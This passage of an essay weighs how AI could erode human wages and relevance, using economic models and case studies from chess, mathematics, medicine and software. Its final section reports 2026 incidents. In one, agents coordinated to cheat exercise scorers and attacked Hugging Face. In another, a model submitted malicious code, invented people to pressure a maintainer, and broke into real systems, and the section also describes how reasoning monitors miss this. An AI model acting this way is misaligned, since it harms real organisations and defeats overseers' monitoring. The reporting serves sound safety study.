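Finally, people own the AI and will spend what it earns. Tabarrok expects much of this money to go to whatever AI has automated least, because automated things become so cheap that people spend little on them. He points out that Google's search engine saves people a lot of work, but they spend little of the gain on Google and much more on restaurants and health care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Horses did not benefit this way, because richer people did not want more of what horses could do.

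Tabarrok does not think any of this guarantees high wages. People may produce more but earn less, because the price of what they make may fall faster than their output rises. Someone who makes twice as much of something that sells for a third of its old price earns a third less. He also describes two futures in which his argument would fail. In one, robots improve while machine intelligence stagnates, so robots replace workers without making society much richer. In the other, people live mostly in virtual reality and spend their money on status goods that only AI can make.

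Tabarrok says that Mowshowitz and another critic, Matthew Barnett, accept his literal claim that AI will not make labour worthless. They object that labour could still be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Barnett's simple model treats AI workers as an enormous addition to the labour force. Wages fall because more workers share the existing machines and factories, and they recover only once investors have built enough new ones. Tabarrok answers that investment and better technology have raised wages over the long run even though the supply of human workers has grown enormously. That is a good reason to doubt that more workers always mean lower wages, but past labour forces grew much more slowly than the number of AI agents can.

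### Wages that rise for years and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) model this race between automation and investment in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises steadily. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

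Future wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The brain's finite computing power suggests that they do, and in that case machines eventually do everything. If there are always harder tasks, there may always be work that only people can do.

In one of their examples, there are ten units of machinery for every worker, and at any automated task a unit does as much as a worker. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of machinery per worker, output per worker Y and the wage w, both set to 1 before any automation, are

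Y = [Φ^5 / K^4 + (1 − Φ)^5]^(−1/4)

w = [Y × (1 − Φ)]^5

The powers of 4 and 5 reflect an assumption that the tasks are strong complements. With K = 10, the formulas give these wages.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 88% | 3.4 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

With ten units of machinery for each worker, wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall 85% while machines take over another 9% of tasks. They reach their lowest point when machines still can't do a tenth of the tasks. Wages rise at first because automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, where they are scarce and valuable. But workers are only an eleventh of the combined number of workers and machines. Once fewer than an eleventh of tasks need a person, some people have to take work that machines also do, and they earn only what a machine earns. Competition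 then brings everyone else's wage down to the same level.

If machines took over another 5% of all tasks each year, wages would rise for about sixteen years, then collapse in less than two years. Jones describes the same pattern of a slow cause and a sudden effect, but here it affects the whole labour market at once.

More machinery would delay the fall, because it would make people scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore also simulate economies that save and invest.

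| Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| There are always harder tasks, and machines take over 1% of those remaining each year | They rise by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
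| There are always harder tasks, but production needs a natural resource in fixed supply | They peak after about 10 years, and people are no longer scarce after 25 |

Even if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages can collapse if machines take over tasks too quickly. In Korinek and Suh's model, with the values they use for saving and productivity, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. At 15% a year, wages still grow, but only a third as fast. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. The exact percentages depend on parameters chosen for illustration. But people who agree that AI will always leave some tasks to people could still disagree about whether wages will rise, because they may expect automation to proceed at different speeds.

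The fourth scenario in the table deserves more attention than it has received. In it, human labour stops being scarce for several years, then becomes scarce again as investment catches up with a burst of automation. A government that saw only the first stage might conclude that human labour was no longer useful, and let skills disappear that the economy would need again within the decade.

Much of this assumes that workers are interchangeable and that automation advances at a fixed speed regardless of wages. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking minority of "superstar" workers can earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value. Average wages could then stay high long after most workers had become easy to replace.

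### Employed, but not missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that people may work forever and earn more than they do now while becoming almost irrelevant to the economy. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, that computing power will grow without limit, and that markets are competitive.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and much of the arts may be supplementary, since the economy could grow without more of them even though people value them. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with computing power that grows forever. Some of the supplementary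 work may never be worth automating.

This is why comparative advantage does not leave any essential work to people alone. If only people grew food and AI did everything else, the economy would have more and more of everything except food, so it would gain from putting some of its computing power into farming.

People can still earn a wage for either kind of work, but like the letter writer's, it cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Unlike hers, this wage does not fall towards zero, because Restrepo assumes that the amount of computing needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. Computing power also remains useful however much of it there is, so its price relative to other goods settles at a positive level. If programmers kept finding ways to do the same work with less computing, the limit on wages would keep falling.

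Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. The argument holds if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of both. Because the argument concerns only total wages, some workers could still lose heavily while others gain.

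Even if wages rise, labour's share of income tends to zero because other income grows faster. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. For labour's share to fall below 1%, the world would need roughly ten million to a billion times its estimated current computing power. Computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that rate the increase would take about 60 to 80 years.

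The true figure could be far smaller, because to replace a worker, a machine may need much less computing than a brain does. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer can do a sum in a single operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

In Restrepo's model, the transition can be gradual or sudden. If AI can do a job but computing power is too scarce to use on it, wages change smoothly as computing power grows and workers move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but no one has yet worked out how to automate the job, employers adopt the method as soon as it exists, and wages can jump up or down. When AI becomes able to do the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, their wages drop at once, as in the O-ring example.

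If AI companies have to ration systems that could already do more jobs, the view that people lose relevance gradually is closer to the truth, whereas people should expect sudden losses if each new model is cheap to run as soon as it can do a job.

### Jobs that exist because a human does them

All these limits on wages apply only if an employer can replace the person. But some customers specifically want a person. Nobody would accept a faster robot as a substitute for an Olympic sprinter.

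Restrepo doubts that this applies as widely as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. Few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In many jobs, customers may value human company mainly because it has so far come with human skill. His argument is weaker where people want a human as well as the skill, as with a priest who hears confession or a musician on stage, because more computing power does not make a machine into a person.

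Workers could still earn well in a rich economy even if people had only a slight preference for human work. If wages fell from 60% to 5% of spending while total spending grew tenfold, workers would earn $50 for every $60 they earned before. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people prefer humans to do "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But the money would have to come largely from people with other income, so workers' pay would depend on how many people owned a share of AI and what they wanted to buy.

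Laws can create demand for people too, for example by requiring a human judge or a doctor's signature. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but that society would give up a growing share of its output. The temptation to repeal such laws would therefore grow every year. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to remain in charge, but with Bommasani they cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting existing arrangements at the expense of progress.

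A singer whose audience wants to hear a human being stays relevant even if a machine could sing as well, because she is needed. But her relevance gives her little power over anything else. If every singer went on strike, people would miss the music, but a strike by everyone who runs the electricity grid would stop the country. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, and that after AGI "we would not be missed". That phrase exaggerates slightly, since friends and audiences would miss the people who stopped working, but governments and companies could carry on without them. The implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on people doing work that governments and companies cannot do without.

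Jobs that exist only by law are harder to classify. Suppose a rule requires a clerk to stamp every insurance decision, and the clerk never rejects one. Without the clerk, customers would get the same decisions faster, so nobody needs the clerk to get what they want. A judge who can refuse to convict is different because prosecutors need her consent, but they need it only because of a law that a legislature can change.

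The same distinction applies to the work that Narayanan expects to remain. He predicts that people will set goals for AI and judge its results instead of doing the work themselves. If they are needed because AI cannot judge well enough, they are relevant, but will stop being so if its judgement improves. If they have these jobs because society has decided that people should, the jobs depend on people's control of the law and so cannot be what keeps people in control.

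## How fast people were displaced where AI overtook them

AI has overtaken the best people at chess, Go and proving theorems, and it beats doctors and programmers on some tests of their work. Three dates matter in each field: when AI matched the best people, when adding a person stopped improving the result, and when people lost work, status or authority. Anyone who cares only about the result stops needing people on the second date. But people may lose their jobs before that date or keep them for decades after it.

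### Chess and Go

Chess programs took about eighteen years to go from beating one grandmaster to beating the best. Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament game in 1988. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in 1997, but programs on lesser hardware were not yet clearly better than the top players. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, without losing a game. No reigning champion has since played a serious match against a top program on even terms.

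Teams of people and computers did best in the years around that match. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov when each had a computer to consult, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. The machines had largely cancelled his advantage in tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines mattered more than the strength of the player.

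People disagree about when human partners stopped helping chess programs. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and take days over a move, and nearly every game between the leading players now ends in a draw, so a good human partner can make almost no difference. On that evidence, people could add something for perhaps ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory.

A little arithmetic explains why such periods end. Suppose that a program gives the right answer with probability a, and that its human partner corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share f of its right answers. The team is then right with probability

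a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

and the partner helps only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). The table assumes a partner who corrects 30% of mistakes and spoils 5% of right answers.

| Program alone | Program with partner | How many times c must exceed f for the partner to help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1 |
| 80% | 82% | 4 |
| 95% | 92% | 19 |
| 99% | 94% | 99 |

This partner stops helping once the program is correct about 86% of the time, even though the partner hasn't become any worse. The formula doesn't include how well the partner would do alone, so someone the program easily beats can still improve the program's results by catching its mistakes.

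Experiments outside chess fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when it was better. They also did relatively well at creating things, such as text, and badly at making decisions. The experiments predate the current generation of models, but the results suggest that as models improve, people will less often add to what the AI can do alone.

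Programs overtook people much faster in Go than in chess. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and won a game against a team of five professionals. Programs improved so quickly that Go never had an era like the one in chess when people and programs played as teams.

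Even so, in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, using a trick that another program had discovered. A human partner who knew the trick could therefore have improved KataGo's play seven years after Lee Sedol's defeat.

Chess and Go players lost authority more than work. A grandmaster's opinion of a position used to settle most arguments, but now a spectator with a phone can spot the world champion's blunder before the champion does. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even the best player in the world could not defeat AI. But chess kept its audience. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, and the two players in the 2024 world championship shared $2.5 million. Professionals also learned from AI. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves and found that Go players made better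 and more original decisions after AlphaGo.

Chess survived as a profession because its audience wants to watch people compete and organisers ban computer help during play, but most work has neither such an audience nor such a ban.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematicians have less protection than game players. A Go professional can keep competing with other people however strong machines become, but once a person or machine has proved a theorem, it stays proved, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

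In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Research problems were being solved much more slowly. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

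Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that, as late as July 2026, a fair number of mathematicians around the field's main international congress had found AI helpful in limited ways and expected it to go on complementing them. Less than seven weeks after a press conference at the congress, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October the company released solutions or partial solutions to 372 more open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many consider the most famous problem in mathematics.

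djbinder tried to measure the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The pace therefore rose at least seventyfold. At that rate the other 68 would last about a year, although they are presumably harder on average than the ones that fell first.

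Counting mentions measures attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance, and gives a narrow conjecture the same weight as one on which hundreds of other results depend. AI companies also pick famous problems because solving them brings publicity, so the top 100 were probably solved faster than ordinary problems. The recent solutions include some that people found with heavy help from AI, so the count cannot show when people stopped being useful.

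OpenAI's October release gives a broader sample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced results on 372, or about one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

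### Where a mathematician still adds something

People contributed little to finding most of these proofs. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average proof took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost perhaps $1,000 to $11,000, which would pay a young researcher for a few months at most. AI therefore passed people on quality and cost at nearly the same time for proving theorems of this kind.

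People still had a visible role in an earlier set of ten results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that people had turned the model's arguments into manuscripts, though they used the same model to do it.

People also contributed the existing mathematics that the model built on. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems. Someone also has to check that a proof addresses the intended problem. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person may still want to confirm that the formal statement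 means the same as the original problem.

Alpöge announced the Riemann result in four pages, but the formal proof is a code archive of 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 working days to finish it.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its signatories include Terence Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, the statement argues that mathematics aims to advance people's "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as to solve problems, and that mass-produced proofs endanger the culture that advances this understanding. Within a week more than 7,000 people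 had signed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of understanding have always changed. People produced the classification of finite simple groups without AI, for instance, and it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, then it needs people by definition, much as an audience that wants a human singer needs one. But nobody is obliged to pay for that understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the October papers could find new uses for the ideas, including practical ones. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only for people who would not be happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

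### Status first, jobs later

Mathematicians lost status within days of the September announcement. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote afterward that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, warned students in Berkeley that they "might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience's anger. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts in October that it felt like the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart.

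Mathematicians' working habits changed nearly as fast. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for Epoch AI. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Some of this rise may reflect greater openness, since mathematicians who used AI in April without saying so might have felt obliged to disclose it by November.

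Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. OpenAI publishes under the company's name, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, took OpenAI's decision to name no authors as a sign that the company no longer regards mathematics as a human endeavour.

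Job losses would take longer to appear, because professors with permanent posts keep them and departments hire once a year. The danger is greater for people who have not started. Henry Bradford worried in the same collection that talented young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) think that AI will reorient mathematicians rather than make them obsolete, and want departments to judge candidates less by papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examination. That would test whether candidates understand mathematics, which a list of theorems no longer does. But these jobs would still depend on funders thinking it worthwhile to pay people who understand mathematics.

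### Doctors

The best evidence that AI has overtaken doctors at diagnosis is a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
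| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials when working on the very hard cases. A journal publishes such cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally refer the patient to a specialist, so the lower row, where the gap is smaller but still large, is a better guide to ordinary practice. Neither set involved examining patients, reassuring them or persuading them to take a medicine.

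By the formula above, doctors who check a system that is right 83% of the time improve on it only if they are about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. Doctors may not yet be good at this. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently left much of its ability unused. They had no special training in working with it, and trained doctors might do better.

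AI's test scores have so far been a poor predictor of medical employment. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts, and radiologists earned on average about 50% more than in 2015, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Systems that read one kind of scan well left radiologists with the other scans and the rest of their work, and hospitals that could process scans faster ordered more of them. General models may handle more of that remaining work, so the past decade is weak evidence of how radiologists will fare in the next.

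In medicine, when doctors lose authority depends on the law. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state.

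The scheme measures whether a doctor's approval changes anything, which most employers never check. If physicians overruled almost none of the first 100 prescriptions, Utah would have a reason to stop requiring their approval. But 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare and dangerous mistake. A fault that harms one patient in 500 has about an 82% chance of harming none of the first 100.

### Programmers

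AI overtook the best programmers at contests in September 2025, when a system from OpenAI solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the leading university competition and the best human team solved eleven. Unlike contest problems, which are short and have answers that a computer can check, ordinary programming involves old code, vague requests and colleagues who have to work with the resulting code.

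AI's share of the code has also grown fast. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Neither figure measures how much programmers still matter. A company where AI writes 95% of the code might work just as well without its programmers, or it might stop within a week because nobody was specifying and checking the code.

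In a 2025 controlled trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published estimates in February 2026. Developers who had taken part before were about 18% quicker with AI and new recruits about 4% quicker, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

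METR distrusted the second result because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks with the most to gain, and probably understated the benefit. Both rounds used tools that are now out of date.

These trials measure how much AI helps a developer, but relevance depends on how much the developer adds to what AI can do alone. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to AI without a developer. The arithmetic of mixed teams shows that AI can make a person much faster even when the person barely improves on what AI would do alone.

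Young programmers lost work before AI could match experienced ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers held up. AI was not the only possible cause, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and borrowing had become more expensive. But those pressures don't obviously explain why the decline was concentrated among young developers.

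### The whole economy

Outside these fields, people have mostly kept their jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend, more than all the layoffs attributed to AI.

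Companies' own explanations for job cuts can overstate or understate AI's effect. A chief executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary. A company that stops hiring because of AI but lays nobody off is missing from counts of AI layoffs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found that junior employment fell in American firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people.

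Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found something similar well beyond software. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was much larger where people used AI to automate work than where they used it for assistance.

A 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is nearly invisible in national figures. If one worker in twelve is in that age group, and a fifth of them work in those occupations, the fall removes about 0.2% of all jobs. The young people affected would find it very hard to start a career, but the unemployment rate would hardly change even if none of them found other work.

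Other studies have found less displacement. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the study could rule out average increases or decreases of more than about 2% in pay or hours, even though many of the workers used chatbots. The study covers a period before AI agents could complete long tasks, when AI was much less able to replace workers.

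Tests of entire jobs try to measure that ability directly. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. At launch, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Several generations of models have come out since, so that score is now mainly a baseline.

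Low scores on such tests can rise quickly once agents become more reliable at each step. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any one of them does. An agent that completes 2.5% of projects gets each step right about 83% of the time. If it improves to 97% per step, it completes 54% of projects. Employers who waited for the score to reach 10% before taking AI seriously might have little time left to prepare. Models had made progress by late 2026, but none met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November test of its own office work, described earlier.

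### Comparing the fields

| Field | AI matched the best people | A person stopped improving the result | People lost work, status or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 to 2006 | Perhaps around 2010 | Authority over analysis from the 2000s, but little work |
| Go | 2016 to 2017 | Almost at once, apart from blind spots | Authority within about a year, but little work |
| Mathematics | 2026, for proving theorems | Autumn 2026 for many proofs, but not for explaining them | Status in September 2026, with effects on jobs still unclear |
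| Medicine | By 2026, in simulated diagnosis | Unclear | Some authority over prescriptions in Utah from 2026 |
| Software | 2025, in contests | Not yet for whole projects | Entry-level jobs from about 2023 |

The time between AI's first successes in a field and its clear superiority has become shorter. Chess programs took 18 years to go from first beating a grandmaster to their last even match with a champion. AlphaGo went from beating its first professional to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. In mathematics, AI went from a gold medal in a contest for school pupils to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. These milestones are too different in kind to form a trend that could be extrapolated, but people in the later fields had less time to adjust.

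The point at which AI matches the best people in a field is a bad predictor of when anyone loses work. The world chess champion lost to a machine in 1997 and his successors still earn a living, while young programmers had trouble finding jobs when AI was still clearly worse than a good programmer. An employer thinking of hiring a beginner compares AI with that beginner, but people who watch chess don't compare the players with AI in this way.

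So far, AI has displaced people quickly within individual tasks but slowly across the economy. In six months, Claude took over most of the questions that Jones and his colleagues used to answer, and in less than two, mathematicians went from expecting AI to complement their work to doubting that anyone needed their proofs. Over the same years, AI had little visible effect on the unemployment rate. This is consistent with both the gradual and the sudden view, because nobody can tell from the national figures for 2026 how close together in time AI will match people at the remaining tasks.

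None of these cases involves AI that is better than people at everything. Displaced people could still do other work. A grandmaster could teach, a mathematician could explain AI's proofs, and a young person who could not find work in software could train as a nurse. An AI that was better than people at everything would also be better at those jobs, and only a preference for human workers or a law would keep people employed.

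People also decide what role humans keep in each of these fields. Chess organisers banned computers from the board, Utah's officials decided how many patients a doctor must review, and universities will choose whether to keep hiring mathematicians. We can't tell from the record as of 2026 how long such decisions would hold against a much more capable AI economy.

Low unemployment is also consistent with both a gradual and a sudden loss of human relevance. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages were still rising when machines could do four fifths of all tasks, but the whole gain was gone by the time they could do nine tenths.

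## Whether people would be warned and would act in time

Employment can stay high until shortly before people lose control or wages collapse, so people would need some other warning. They would also need to be willing and still able to act on it. Writers who expect a sudden loss of control mostly doubt that a warning would come, because they think a capable system would hide its aims until it could win. Those who expect a gradual loss worry more that people would welcome each step, and that each step would leave them less able to object to the next.

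In 2026 people had some practice at responding to warnings about AI. AI agents attacked real organisations in July, and by December politicians and AI companies were arguing about how to slow AI development.

### Two incidents in July

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could solve hacking exercises. One agent concluded that it could not solve its exercise honestly, and on 8 July it left a message on what became a message board for other agents, each supposedly working alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in the records. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat. About 1,200 used the message board that week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that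 hosts AI models and data, most often to learn how the exercises were scored so that their cheating would pass. They worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The second incident began on 25 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and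 stopped every run within an hour.

In these incidents, OpenAI and AISI lost control of their agents for some days and then regained it. The losses were small, and they were sudden by the earlier test, which compares how long a loss takes with how long people need to respond. AISI took about three days to notice its loss of control but only an hour to act.

Noticing can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude, told that it was in a simulation without internet access, broke into real systems because someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 records. It had missed a set of records, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, so nobody could respond to it for seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found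 nothing else as serious.

Institutions further from the computers took weeks or months.

| Event | Time after the first message on 8 July |
|---|---|
| Agents have a general way to cheat | Within 4 hours |
| OpenAI says it will slow model development | 6 weeks |
| METR and Redwood publish their findings | 7 weeks |
| A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 12 weeks |
| California sues OpenAI | 19 weeks |

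METR's president testified at a U.S. Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Los Angeles Times reported California's lawsuit against OpenAI in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Twelve weeks is fast for a legislature, but the agents shared their method in about one five-hundredth of that time.

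### What a warning is worth

The incidents were warnings too, and people heeded them to some extent. They fit the view that AI systems will misbehave openly long before any could take over. But OpenAI's agents were trying to pass an exercise, they were not very careful, and investigators could read their reasoning. So the incidents show that some warnings come early, but not that a more careful system would give one.

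In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary the model resumed its work from, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. But when left to carry on with its task, it attacked just as often as before. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would hurt real people.

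Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to find out. Reading its reasoning works better, but not reliably. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm. Mythos 5 often convinced itself that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such files. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may find an innocent explanation there. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in an incident during the company's own testing.

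Newer Claude models attacked less in these tests, and one, Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. They also said more often that they might be in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in none of 100 tests. If it mistook them all for real work, the tester can be 95% confident that it would attack less than about 3% of the time. If it recognised 80 as tests and behaves differently in tests it recognises, only the other 20 count, and the limit rises to about 14%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

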